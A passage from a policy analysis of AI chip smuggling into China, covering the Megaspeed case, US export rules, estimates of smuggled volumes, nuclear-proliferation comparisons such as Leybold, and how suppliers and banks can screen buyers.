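On the day Jensen Huang resigned, Singapore published the results of its inquiry so far. In February 2026 the police had found insufficient evidence that Alice Huang had committed offences over the server declarations. They gave her a stern warning for the inaccurate information, returned her passport and barred her from coming back. They were still investigating Megaspeed and six other people, none of whom had been in Singapore since the inquiry began.

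The police needed records from the countries at both ends of the route to establish whether the servers had left Malaysia. They asked the server maker, Super Micro, which gave limited cooperation, and then asked the US authorities for help with the company. Koh (2026) reported in *Alice Huang barred from re-entering Singapore after providing inaccurate information to police* that Singapore repeated this request several times from September 2025 and received little in return. "Insufficient evidence" therefore describes what the police could obtain and does not clear anyone of moving the servers out of Malaysia.

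Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and said on 12 November that it had cooperated with US authorities and took its obligations seriously. According to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026), it has hired an American law firm to carry out a "comprehensive census" of its GPUs and independently check its compliance. If the firm finds every GPU in place, with a genuine serial number, that would be good evidence that Megaspeed had not shipped them to China, but it would not show who controls the company.

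Malaysia's trade ministry said the next day that it was working with customs to find out whether Speedmatrix had re-exported chips. It also said it had never cleared either company, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia probes possible chip re-exports by S'pore-based Megaspeed's subsidiary SpeedMatrix* (2026).

On 23 November BIS announced that it was adding Megaspeed, its parent Swiftdata, four Malaysian and Thai affiliates and Alibaba's Apex to the Entity List. It cited a "significant risk" that they were, or would become, involved in diversion. The rule does not state that a diversion took place, as Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) pointed out. McGuire questioned whether the listing could stop sales of chips made outside the United States, because it lacked a footnote that BIS usually includes for that purpose. BIS replied that its existing chip rules cover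 those sales.

The best public evidence of physical shipment concerns Shanghai. Two Chinese firms installed Blackwell chips in a data centre there linked to Alice Huang, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Free Malaysia Today as *Nvidia’s Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026). Chinese financing records also describe a 72-GPU rack of the newest Blackwell type as security for a $14 million loan in Shanghai. The Taiwanese server maker Gigabyte said it had shipped racks to Malaysia under an export licence, according to EconoTimes' *Gigabyte Says Blackwell Racks Were Shipped to Malaysia Under an Export License* (2026).

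If a rack went to Malaysia and is now in Shanghai, a licence to ship it to Malaysia would not have covered moving it onward to Shanghai. But a data centre's link to a former executive does not show that Megaspeed ever owned the equipment inside. Gigabyte's sales records could identify the first buyer, and serial numbers could connect that sale to the rack in Shanghai.

### What the two sides are arguing about

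At the Senate hearing, Jensen Huang accepted that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, challenged his earlier statements that Nvidia had found no evidence of diversion. "It was not a lie," he replied. "It is my belief that Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China." He also said Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them.

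McGuire leaves open whether Nvidia ignored warning signs and expects investigators to determine what the company knew. He still sees, at a minimum, a massive compliance failure inside Nvidia, and he complains that Huang could not or would not tell the senators how many chips had gone to Megaspeed. Warren went further and accused Huang of misleading investors and the public about diversion.

Huang's answer was about chips going to China, so it could be true even if Megaspeed was secretly Chinese and rented every chip it owned to Alibaba. McGuire's strongest points, the change of owner and the quick certification, suggest hidden Chinese control but reveal little about where the chips are. It is also hard to see how Huang can be confident about the chips when, by his own account, Megaspeed did not seem to want his staff to look in some of the boxes.

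The amount of illegal trade depends heavily on who controlled Megaspeed. If its real headquarters were in China, every unlicensed export of restricted chips to it after 17 November 2023 broke the rules. Those exports could make up most of the $4.6 billion, even if no server left Malaysia. If Megaspeed was a genuine Singapore company and kept its servers where it said, the same purchases were lawful, and so was renting the servers to Alibaba until 19 November 2026. If it was genuine but sent some servers on to China, only those servers count as illegal trade.

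A violation could have taken place without Nvidia, the supplier, being to blame. But because awareness of a high probability of a violation counts as knowledge, Nvidia could be liable if it ignored obvious signs, even if nobody at the company knew the truth.

Alibaba's deposits make control harder to judge. A customer that deposits billions of dollars in advance and books the capacity for years has much of an owner's control, because it decides what the machines do and nobody else can use them during that time. Under the 2023 rule it is still a customer, because the test concerns headquarters and parent companies. The rental rule now covers such an arrangement regardless of who the real owner is. If Megaspeed's GPUs were all H100s, they would total about 180 times the threshold.

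### Rented chips and copied designs

Nuclear investigators had already dealt with transfers in which no goods crossed a border. Customs officers could not stop a digital copy of a centrifuge drawing or a lesson given to a Libyan technician. They also have nothing to inspect when a company in China rents a server in Malaysia, because only data passes between the two. In both cases, investigators have to look for contracts, payments, messages and people willing to talk.

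American export law treated the two differently, because BIS distinguished between copying something and using it where it was. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* explains that BIS had long counted making software available for download abroad as an export. BIS did not count letting a foreigner use the software on an American server as an export, provided that the user could not download it and received no controlled technology. The recipient of a centrifuge drawing keeps it, whereas someone who rents a chip never possesses it.

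The comparison between the two trades fails here because a data-centre operator can close a customer's account in minutes, leaving the customer with no chips, but nobody can withdraw a copied design. Investigators could not be sure they had found every copy of Khan's design, and Iran was still building machines to a 1970s design when inspectors reached Natanz in 2003.

Investigators also have more chances to detect rental than the handover of a drawing, which may happen only once. A company that rents thousands of chips pays for them every month, and the operator has to keep the machines powered, repaired and connected for that customer. Records of this build up in a country where the police may be willing to request them.

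Someone still has to end the rental. Under the new rule, data centres that continue without a licence may "face future export restrictions". That should worry an operator that wants more chips, but it is a weaker threat to Megaspeed, which is already on the Entity List and can expect BIS to refuse its applications. Megaspeed would lose little more by continuing to serve Alibaba with its existing servers, at least until they need American spare parts. The governments of Malaysia and Thailand could do more to end the rental, if their laws allow it and they choose to.

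Closing an account also does not undo the work a customer has already done. Companies rent chips partly to train AI models, and a trained model is a file that its owner can copy to China before the account closes. After that, the model is as hard to recall as a centrifuge drawing, and it is easier to use. Iran needed about twenty years to get from Khan's drawings to industrial-scale enrichment, whereas a model runs on any suitable computer. But models lose their value much faster than centrifuge designs because competitors keep releasing better ones, and a company needs more computing power to train a successor or serve millions of users.

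A chip smuggled into China is easier to replace than a trained model but much harder to take away than a rented chip. It works until it breaks or becomes obsolete, and no foreign operator can switch off its user's access. Officials therefore have more reason to prevent physical shipment in advance than any other form of diversion. If they allow a rental and later regret it, they can end the customer's access, but they cannot get back any models the customer has already trained.

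## Quantity: how much gets through and how much matters

No government publishes a count of smuggled AI chips. Customs records list what traders declare, and indictments cover only the shipments that investigators discovered. Researchers have had to estimate the size of the trade from partial evidence, and since 2023 their estimates have risen from hundreds of chips a year to hundreds of thousands.

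### The estimates

When the chip controls were a year old, Grunewald and Aird (2023) wrote *AI chip smuggling into China* for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. They expected hundreds of controlled chips to reach China in 2023. For 2025, they forecast 5,500, with a 95 percent range of 150 to 200,000, if China-linked groups tried to smuggle on a large scale and governments took no new measures against them.

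The forecast is based partly on two hypothetical schemes. Shell companies placing small orders with distributors might smuggle about 1,500 chips in a year, while a few real cloud companies acting as fronts and buying in bulk might smuggle 14,000. The forecast also allows for a general sense that large-scale smuggling is harder than it looks.

In a June 2025 paper that Grunewald co-wrote, CNAS estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024. CNAS built a model of the trade and ran it many times, drawing at random from plausible ranges for inputs such as the number of front companies and the size of their orders. It also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. The sellers' claimed stock implied a total of around 100,000 H100s, though CNAS thought these claims were probably unreliable.

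*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published in spring 2026 by ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, extended the CNAS figure to 2025 with a similar model. Its median estimate was 240,000 H100-equivalents before prosecutors announced the Super Micro case, which raised it to 312,000.

*Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI, estimated the trade from both ends. On the supply side, Epoch added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists had described as diverted or missing, reduced the total to allow for false or exaggerated allegations, and scaled it up to account for undiscovered cases. It left out attempts known to have failed. Hsu, for example, agreed to buy more than 7,000 chips from Lenovo, but Epoch counted only the 1,776 that probably reached China. The median estimate was 530,000 H100-equivalents.

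On the Chinese side, Epoch multiplied the likely number of resellers (38 to 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each might sell in a year (roughly 200 to 12,000), then added an allowance for companies that arrange their own smuggling. This gave a median of 700,000, and combining the two methods gave 660,000.

| Estimate | Period | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Aird (forecast made in 2023) | 2025 | 5,500 chips | 150 to 200,000 |
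| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | About 17,000 to 770,000 |
| ChinaTalk | To the end of 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | To the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The three later estimates broadly agree, but that is weak evidence that they are right. ChinaTalk took its 2024 figure from CNAS, Epoch borrowed CNAS's assumptions about resellers, and all three relied on many of the same news reports.

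But the 2023 forecast was clearly too low. Epoch AI's median estimate for 2025 is 280,000 chips, about 50 times the forecast and above the top of its range. Even the $510 million worth of servers that the Super Micro defendants allegedly diverted in three weeks would hold about 16,000 chips at $31,000 each. Grunewald and Aird were right that bulk buying would be the more productive method. The Super Micro and Megaspeed cases, each involving one very large buyer, account for about 90 percent of the computing power on Epoch's list.

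Trade statistics provide a check that does not depend on court cases. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Smugglers have good reason to mislead Malaysian officials but less reason to mislead Chinese ones, since selling the chips is legal in China. At $31,000 a chip, the $3.2 billion gap would equal about 100,000 chips. Some of the gap may be innocent, because countries sometimes record the origin and value of goods differently. But its size makes it hard to believe that smugglers move only a few thousand chips a year.

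### Smuggled chips as a share of China's computing power

ChinaTalk estimated the total computing power available to Chinese companies at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. A colleague who worked backwards from the needs of Chinese AI models independently reached almost the same total, but the agreement does not confirm how much came from each source.

| Source of computing power | H100-equivalents | Share |
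|---|---|---|
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 36% |
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 32% |
| Bought legally from foreign companies | 460,000 | 16% |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 16% |

On these figures, smuggled chips make up a quarter of the computing power inside China. They would make up about a third if Epoch's higher median is right, and more than half at the top of Epoch's range.

Smuggled chips provide only about 3 percent of global AI computing power, by Epoch's median estimate, but a much larger share of China's, which the controls are meant to limit. Nvidia has called smuggling "a drop in the bucket", according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*, which is a fair description only of its place in the world market.

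Chinese companies also have few good substitutes. Epoch AI expects Huawei, the leading Chinese maker of AI chips, to produce less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Legal imports of the H200 have so far added little. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimated that only about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China by November, compared with the 280,000 chips that Epoch thinks smugglers delivered in 2025.

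### How much is caught

Governments rarely publish the value of what they seize. US authorities seized more than $50 million in Nvidia products and cash in Operation Gatekeeper. In October 2026, Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million worth of servers declared as electric components, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). The cargo held 30 servers, and officials did not name the chips, the buyer or the destination, as Popular AI's *Malaysia seized $12 million in AI servers* (2026) noted.

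The two seizures total about $62 million. The cases on Epoch's list are worth nearly $5 billion, and its median estimate of 466,000 smuggled chips would be worth about $14 billion at the same average price. The seizures are therefore a little over 1 percent of the alleged trade and less than half a percent of the estimated trade. The true share is probably higher, because officials also stop shipments without announcing a value, as they did with two of Janford's four alleged exports.

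Investigators discover far more smuggling than they stop, because one arrest can reveal years of earlier shipments. Nobody knows what share they discover. Epoch assumed about 25 percent, with a range of 10 to 80 percent, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion (25 percent) and corporate fraud (33 percent). Chip smuggling may be easier or harder to detect than those crimes, so their rates may not apply to it.

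The result depends largely on the share of the trade that investigators and journalists are assumed to have discovered, as a rough version of Epoch's calculation shows. Epoch's list of cases adds up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch assumed that between half and all of the Super Micro servers reached China, and between none and all of the missing Megaspeed chips. Using the middle of each range reduces the total to about 190,000, and deducting a fifth for inaccurate reports reduces it to about 150,000. The whole trade would then be about 600,000 if a quarter of it has been discovered, about 190,000 if 80 percent has, and about 1.5 million if only 10 percent has.

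Megaspeed's place on the list is also in doubt. Epoch included 50,000 of its chips because a late-2025 Nvidia audit found only about 86,000 of the 136,000 that Megaspeed had reportedly imported. According to Grunewald, Nvidia later said that visits to more warehouses had located "substantially" all of them, but gave no count. Two of the eight data-centre operators that Nvidia said it had visited told reporters they did not have Megaspeed's servers. Without Megaspeed, the rough calculation gives about 430,000 instead of 600,000.

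Another claim points the other way. Two people who know Alice Huang reportedly said that she helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned chips, worth at least $7.5 billion, into China. If so, one person's contacts would account for more than half of Epoch's median estimate of the number of chips. The claim is second-hand, and some of the chips may already be in the Megaspeed figures, but it shows how much one unproven allegation could change the estimate.

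### Chains and sums

Even a low seizure rate can do great damage to a nuclear programme, because a centrifuge plant cannot work if one essential part is missing. Libya's faster centrifuges were useless without rotors, however many other parts arrived. A seizure can also reveal a programme, and the seizure of one small cargo from the ship BBC China helped expose all of Libya's.

Each AI chip that gets through adds computing power, even if others are seized. A nuclear plant may need every item on its list. If it depends on ten scarce items, and each has a 90 percent chance of arriving, the chance that all ten arrive is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent. A company expecting ten equal shipments of AI servers, with the same chance for each, would on average receive 90 percent of the computing power it ordered. The nuclear buyer can usually reorder a lost item, so the loss may delay the plant rather than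 stop it, but the other nine items are of little use until the replacement arrives.

The same difference matters when a shipment can expose the network that sent it. If each shipment has a 5 percent chance of doing so, the network has about a 36 percent chance (0.95²⁰) of surviving 20 shipments. A nuclear buyer who needs all 20 therefore has only about that chance of finishing the plant.

A chip-smuggling network with the same odds would deliver about 12 of its 20 shipments on average, even if the authorities seized the shipment that exposed it and blocked all later ones. If 20 unconnected groups sent one shipment each, about 19 would arrive. Khan could not divide his business this way because only a few people could supply the designs and the most difficult parts.

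The 5 percent is only an illustration, and real risks are not independent, because one bank record or informer can expose many shipments at once. But officials may take a long time to act on what they learn, as they did with Khan, or learn of a shipment only after it has arrived, as has usually happened in the American chip cases.

### The smuggler's break-even point

Seizures could also end the trade by making it unprofitable. Suppose a smuggler pays 1 for a chip and sells it for 1 + m, where m is the premium over cost. If the authorities seize a fraction L of the chips, each chip bought brings in (1 − L)(1 + m) on average. The smuggler breaks even when this equals 1, which gives

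L = m / (1 + m).

Epoch AI reports resale prices of 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, at which sellers would break even after losing between a third and half of their chips. Individual deals vary more. In one, servers worth about $50 million sold for $103 million, so the sellers could have lost half of them and still recovered their costs. In another, goods worth $180 million sold for $230 million, and a loss of 22 percent would have erased the profit.

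Other expenses lower the break-even loss rate. If freight, brokers and false paperwork add 20 percent to the cost of each chip, a trade with a 50 percent premium breaks even when 20 percent of the chips are lost. That is still many times the share that governments are known to have seized. Seizures would have to become far more common to make smuggling unprofitable, unless the premium fell sharply.

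The risk of prison is hard to include in this calculation. A smuggler can spread the cost of a lost cargo over the next ten, but a prison sentence falls on one person and may end his business. A small chance of conviction could therefore deter a smuggler who would accept a much larger chance of losing a cargo. But the rewards are also high. CNAS calculated that smugglers probably made about $140 million in profit from just three reported cases, while BIS had about $55 million a year to enforce all US export controls.

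The premium is one effect of the controls. A Chinese company that pays 50 percent more for its chips gets a third less computing power for the same money, and one that pays double gets half. If Epoch's median of 466,000 chips sold for 50 percent above an average price of $31,000, the buyers paid about $7 billion extra. Iran paid a similar percentage premium for its MKS transducers, but it needed so few that the total was small. A high price restrains chip buyers more because they need so many chips.

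Whether the premium lasts is less clear. According to a September 2024 Financial Times headline cited by CNAS, Nvidia's chips were cheaper to rent in China than in the United States. Chinese rental companies also had older, slower chips bought legally, so cheap rentals do not prove that smuggled chips were cheap. They do suggest that scarcity did not raise costs for every Chinese user.

### When chips do not simply add up

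Training a large AI model requires thousands of chips in one place, connected by fast networks. A common estimate is that OpenAI trained GPT-4, its leading model of 2023, on about 25,000 A100s, equivalent to roughly 8,000 H100s. Epoch's median estimate for smuggled chips is more than 80 times that, about as much as the American AI company xAI had at the end of 2025. But if the smuggled chips are scattered among hundreds of owners, they cannot be used for one large training run.

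Reports from the Chinese market suggest that many smuggled chips are scattered among different buyers. One seller told the New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described a single order for 2,000. *Covert Compute* (Kondi 2026), an investigation for the research organisation C4ADS, identified university purchases as one of three routes by which restricted Nvidia chips probably reach Chinese users. Buyers like these can do research, adapt existing models or run chatbots, but they cannot train a model to rival the best American ones.

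Larger collections probably exist. The Financial Times reported that one reseller, Gate of the Era, handled almost $400 million of chips during three months of 2025. If a single customer had bought them all, that customer would have had roughly twice the raw computing power of GPT-4's training cluster. But big orders are easier to notice. The $120 million order for 2,400 H100s was large enough to trigger an on-site inspection by Nvidia, according to a news report that Epoch quotes.

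Even a training run does not require an exact number of chips. A company with 10 percent fewer chips can train the same model in about 11 percent more time, provided the remaining chips have enough memory and work well together. A centrifuge plant missing a tenth of its rotors could likewise run its other centrifuges, but a plant with no rotors could not run at all.

Repairs may be a bigger problem for smugglers' customers. ChinaTalk questioned how usable smuggled chips were in large clusters, because Nvidia would not service them and it was unclear how well other engineers could. A failed chip may need a smuggled replacement. Small users can work around a few broken servers, but a long training run on thousands of linked chips suffers more interruptions. Estimates based on the number of chips delivered therefore probably overstate working computing power, and ChinaTalk did not deduct burned-out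 chips.

Chips also lose value quickly as better ones appear. An Nvidia B200 does about two and a half times as many calculations a second as an H100. Emberson calculated in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the world's total AI computing power has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022. At that rate, a stock of chips equal to 3 percent of the world total would fall to about 1 percent in a year if its owners added nothing.

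AI chips lose their competitive value quickly, whereas centrifuge designs stayed useful for decades. Holding up a cargo of chips for a year takes away much of that value even if the buyer eventually gets it, so delay is more useful to governments than a simple count of the chips that get through suggests. Smugglers also have to keep resupplying their customers, and every new shipment brings another chance of exposure.

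Old chips remain useful for less demanding work, however. The Janford group allegedly sent A100s to China in late 2024, more than four years after Nvidia released them. A model can also be dangerous without the newest chips if its owner wants it for a particular military or surveillance task. Whether Chinese developers fall behind the best American companies matters most if the controls are meant to preserve a lead over China.

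Manufacturing AI chips is much more like a chain. Huawei cannot assemble an AI chip without high-bandwidth memory, which is fast memory placed next to the processor. Epoch AI considers the supply of this memory the main limit on Huawei's output for now. If Huawei had only memory made in China, its production of computing power could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. Stopping a shipment of high-bandwidth memory could leave Huawei with processors it cannot use.

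### The amount needed for one weapon

Nuclear inspectors use a threshold that has no equivalent for chips. The IAEA defines a "significant quantity" as the approximate amount of nuclear material at which it cannot rule out that a bomb could be made. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or enough highly enriched uranium to contain 25 kilograms of uranium-235.

Because of this threshold, even a small percentage of a nuclear stockpile can matter a great deal. The 440.9 kilograms of uranium that Iran had enriched to as much as 60 percent by June 2025 contained up to about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or ten significant quantities. A tenth of that stockpile, about 44 kilograms, would be enough for one bomb after further enrichment. By contrast, a tenth of China's smuggled chips would provide only a tenth of their total computing power.

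The threshold also limits what governments gain by intercepting centrifuges once a buyer can assemble them. Interdiction worked best while the buyer lacked a scarce part and could not run a plant. If Libya had been able to assemble its centrifuges, stopping 90 percent of the 10,000 it ordered would have slowed production, but the remaining 1,000 could still have made enough uranium for about one weapon a year.

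There is no agreed number of chips at which a country gains a capability it previously lacked. The licence threshold for renting out computing power, about 760 H100-equivalents, is only the point at which American officials want to examine a deal, and a company with 700 can do nearly as much as one with 800. A government trying to keep China from having any advanced AI would fail if it stopped only half the smuggled chips. If the government instead wants to limit China's computing power, stopping half the chips achieves half of what stopping all of them would, as long as buyers do not replace the lost chips by renting others or using Chinese ones.

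## Screening buyers: what suppliers, banks and inspectors can see

Officials seize only a small fraction of the chips smugglers move, so the best chance to stop a shipment usually comes earlier, when a supplier decides whether to believe a buyer. Some nuclear suppliers became good at judging buyers, but they had advantages that sellers of AI servers only partly share.

### How nuclear suppliers became detectors

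A company that makes vacuum furnaces or pressure transducers knows most of the serious buyers in its field and roughly how much equipment a factory of a given size needs. A trading company that asks for hundreds of instruments and cannot explain their purpose is easy to notice, which is why Iran ordered MKS transducers in small batches. In *Building a Corporate Nonproliferation Ethic*, Albright and Gray (1993) reported that some firms, besides refusing such orders, had tipped off their governments and helped with sting operations.

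Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group notify one another of refusals because a refusal achieves little if the buyer can get the same goods elsewhere. The notice warns other governments about a buyer they may not know. It also makes refusing easier by reassuring the first government that a foreign competitor will not simply take the order.

A buyer can still come back under a new name. The notices also go to governments, so the company that receives the next enquiry may not have seen them.

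### Leybold's change of practice

Leybold, the German vacuum equipment maker, learned to refuse orders only after a scandal. In the 1970s and 1980s it sold equipment to nuclear programmes in Iraq, Pakistan and South Africa that international inspectors did not monitor. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors traced two of its electron beam welders to Iraq's secret centrifuge programme. They at first suspected that Leybold had fitted the welders with special holders for centrifuge rotors, which would have meant its staff knew what the machines were for. Leybold said the holders were standard for any cylindrical tube, and the inspectors came to find this plausible.

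Leybold's managers said the employees involved did not know that centrifuge makers used such welders, so the orders did not seem suspicious to them. When two officials from Iraq's weapons programme visited Leybold in November 1982 to ask about welders, they did not disclose why they wanted them.

Suppliers did not always deal with weapons programmes out of ignorance. *Creation of Leybold's Internal Compliance System* (Albright, 2002) cites an Iraqi official's trip report from the mid-1980s indicating that Leybold's negotiators knew Iraq wanted a foundry to make uranium metal for nuclear weapons. Iraq never bought the foundry, Leybold denied knowingly supplying any weapons programme, and investigations in the United States and Germany led to no successful prosecutions.

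Leybold lost business in Japan and the United States because of bad publicity. In October 1990 it brought in new managers under Horst Heidsieck, who dismissed some staff, including one very senior official. The company opened an export control office in 1991. In 1992 it published a charter that committed it to refuse any sale, even a legal one, that it had reason to believe would help a country of concern build nuclear weapons.

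Employees now had to fill in a form at each stage of an order, from the first price request to shipment. One form had 26 questions about the customer, including whether a middleman was involved, whether the customer was offering unusually good payment terms, and whether Leybold's engineers would be allowed into the rest of the plant. The shipping department could not release goods without the export office's signature, even to a customer in Germany. German law also made Heidsieck personally accountable for any illegal exports.

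By 1993 the office had handled about 3,500 cases. It kept a database of enquiries so that it could recognise a request resubmitted under another name. After India failed to get one item, the same request arrived from a trading company in Bangkok and then from a firm in Moscow. Leybold turned both down. Bernhard Herkert, who ran the office, said this kind of thing had happened "more than once".

The policy cost Leybold tens of millions of Deutschmarks in lost orders. The company refused to supply spare parts for about 100 pumps at an Israeli nuclear research centre. It also refused to start up a furnace it had already sold to India, and had to pay the Indian buyer a substantial penalty.

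Most of what is known about the results comes from Leybold's own managers, and nobody has measured how many bad orders they missed. In a complaint that still applies to chips, the managers said they often could not get a reliable or timely answer when they asked the German and American governments about a doubtful customer. Neither country had a central database of front companies, and much of what officials knew was classified.

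### What each seller of a chip knows

An AI chip changes hands more often than a vacuum furnace. Nvidia designs it, TSMC manufactures it, and Nvidia sells it mostly to server makers such as Super Micro and Dell. The server makers sell their servers to data-centre operators and cloud companies, directly or through distributors and resellers. Cloud companies then rent the chips to users.

*Computers Being Smuggled With Our Chips* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) reports that Jensen Huang described this chain to the Senate banking committee to explain why Nvidia's products are hard to monitor. McGuire says Huang also argued that he could not be held accountable for whom his customers sold to.

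| Seller | What it usually knows | What it usually cannot confirm |
|---|---|---|
| Chip designer | The server makers, the biggest final customers and the cloud companies it certifies | Where most servers go after the server maker sells them |
| Server maker | Who placed the order, how many servers they want and the delivery address | Whether the buyer will keep them |
| Distributor or reseller | The next buyer's name and how it pays | Whether that buyer has a data centre at all |
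| Cloud company | Its customers' accounts, payments and level of use | Who stands behind a customer |

Each sale makes it harder for the original supplier to know who has the chips. Lenovo had only Hsu's own account of himself and his plans, and Nvidia was one sale further removed from him.

Leybold's database could catch only the requests that came back to Leybold. Nvidia could track buyers across competing server makers, because nearly every order for an Nvidia server depends on its chips. If Dell refused a buyer who then went to Super Micro, Nvidia could match the two requests, provided both server makers passed on the buyer's name. Nvidia could then do for chips what the nuclear suppliers' notices do for dual-use goods. The server makers might object, because a customer list is commercially valuable, and the system would miss second-hand sales.

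No such system stopped Megaspeed, which reportedly kept receiving chips from other companies after Nvidia stopped selling to it. Nvidia announced on 30 November 2026, three days before Huang's Senate testimony, that it was expanding its export control programmes (Dille 2026, *Nvidia announces expanded export control and national security programs*).

Governments have had few licence refusals to share with each other, because most buyers in Singapore or Malaysia did not need a licence until November 2026. The new rule will lead to refusals, but there is no group of supplier countries to share them with.

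### The warning signs

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (May 2025) lists 11 warning signs for sellers. They include a customer that had never received advanced chips before the controls began in October 2022, or that has received far more of them since. It is also a warning sign if the customer's address is a home, a law office or a virtual office, if it matches that of a company on a US blacklist, or if nobody will say where the servers will be installed. Other signs include a buyer in an unrelated business, such as a freight forwarder, and a cloud company that will not confirm that its users are headquartered outside China.

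Under the guidance, sellers should also find out when a new customer was incorporated and who owns it. They should get a written statement from the data centre that the customer may operate there, and preferably visit or send an independent auditor.

Another warning sign is a data centre operator that cannot show it has enough power, cooling and space. This is one of the more useful tests because a power supply is hard to fake. A server with eight H100s can draw about 10 kilowatts, so a buyer of 100 servers needs about a megawatt before cooling. BIS recommends extra scrutiny of data centres of 10 megawatts or more, which is enough for roughly 7,000 H100s. The 2026 threshold for renting chips to Chinese companies is about 760 H100-equivalents, which need only about one megawatt.

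Morrison Foerster pointed out that many of the alleged smuggling schemes showed these signs. The list matches them partly because BIS drew it up in response to schemes it had already found, so the match does not show that the list would catch new ones. Smugglers can also read the list and evade it, for example by buying an old company instead of registering a new one.

Megaspeed would have shown some of the guidance's warning signs but not others. Its age would have raised no concern, but it had never run a data centre when it began buying, and with Alibaba as a major customer it could not have said that its users were not Chinese. The guidance appeared only a month before Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed. The Aperia Group, which had a plausible use for servers, would probably have shown fewer warning signs.

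The 2025 list was advisory, but a seller who ignores a published warning sign will find it harder to plead ignorance later. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) raised its demands in 2026. Its May guidance on the headquarters rule, explained in *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau* (Wise, 2026), meant that a seller could not rely on a delivery address outside China. Its November rule requires data centres, foreign chip factories and chip exporters to carry out "robust due diligence" on customers, including into any direct or indirect Chinese ownership or control. Ownership is probably the hardest of these for a seller to check, because company registers can be misleading, as Megaspeed's entry was.

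### What banks and freight companies can add

A bank can see who is paying. Morrison Foerster advises banks to look for payments from companies not named in the shipping papers, and for young companies that start making large international payments soon after a new export control. Both signs appear in the case of ALX, a new company that allegedly received about $1 million from a company in China that was not one of its listed customers.

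US banks must already report suspicious transactions to the Treasury, so officials would not need to create a new reporting system. But a bank often does not know what a payment is for, and a transfer from China to a Californian electronics company is ordinary. Lenders can learn more because they want to know what secures a loan. Reporters learned of the Blackwell rack in Shanghai partly from Chinese financing records.

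Freight companies can see where goods go next. A forwarder that delivers servers to a warehouse in Kuala Lumpur and collects them a week later for shipment to Hong Kong has better evidence of diversion than the manufacturer is likely to have. Requests for relabeling, repacking or unusual storage are also warning signs. However, prosecutors say that logistics firms took part in several of the schemes, and an honest firm can report only the shipments that smugglers bring to it.

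A smuggler may therefore deceive the seller, the bank and the freight company separately, even when comparing their records could expose the deception. The seller has the name of the supposed end user, the bank has the name of the payer, and the freight company has the next address. At present, investigators are usually the ones who compare these records, and they do so after the goods have gone.

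### Why most alarms can be false

Even a good check produces mostly false alarms if bad orders are rare enough. Suppose a check catches 90 percent of bad orders and wrongly flags 5 percent of good ones. If p is the share of all orders that are bad, the share of flagged orders that really are bad is

0.9p / (0.9p + 0.05(1 − p)).

| Share of orders that are bad | Bad orders flagged | Good orders flagged | Flags that are right |
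|---|---|---|---|
| One in three | 90 of 100 | 10 of 200 | 90% |
| Three in a hundred | 270 of 300 | 485 of 9,700 | 36% |
| One in a hundred | 90 of 100 | 495 of 9,900 | 15% |

The check is equally accurate in every row. What changes is the number of honest buyers who pass through it.

Nobody has measured the real share of orders that are bad. A maker of specialised nuclear equipment that gets an enquiry from an unknown trading company may be near the top of the table, and server sellers are probably lower down. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips make up about 3 percent of the world's AI computing power. If the same share of orders were bad, about one flag in three would be correct. But smugglers may place many small orders or a few large ones, so their share of orders could be quite different from their share of chips.

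When only 15 percent of flags are correct, more than five of every six flagged customers are honest. Each of them faces a delay and may take its business elsewhere, and sales staff learn to treat flags as a nuisance. Catching every bad order would raise the share of correct flags only to 17 percent, while cutting false alarms from 5 percent of good orders to 1 percent would raise it to 48 percent.

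### Large orders from new buyers

Sellers can concentrate their screening on large orders from buyers with no track record of running data centres. A few customers place most of the large orders, and a seller already knows a lot about a company that has run data centres for ten years.

Suppose 100 of 10,000 orders are bad, and 200 are large orders from new buyers. If 40 of those 200 are bad, the same check applied to that group flags 36 of the 40 bad orders and 8 of the 160 good ones, so 82 percent of the orders it flags are bad.

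That is too optimistic, because an honest new cloud company looks much like a front company. Both are young and heavily in debt, with no history of buying chips. If the check wrongly flags a quarter of the honest buyers in this group, it flags 40 honest buyers and 36 bad ones, so fewer than half of its flags are right. Still, the seller has only 76 orders to investigate, compared with 585 if it applies the original check to everyone.

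This approach doesn't cover the other 60 bad orders, but they may not contain many chips. If the large orders average 1,000 chips and the others 100, the 40 large bad orders account for 87 percent of the smuggled chips. The known cases suggest a similar concentration, since Super Micro's alleged buyer and Megaspeed dominate Epoch AI's list. The list may overstate the concentration, because investigators and journalists are more likely to find very large schemes.

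Smugglers could respond by splitting their orders, as Iran did with transducers. Many Chinese buyers already ask for only a few hundred chips at a time. But each extra order needs another buyer with a believable business, or a seller may notice that several customers share a director, an address or a source of money.

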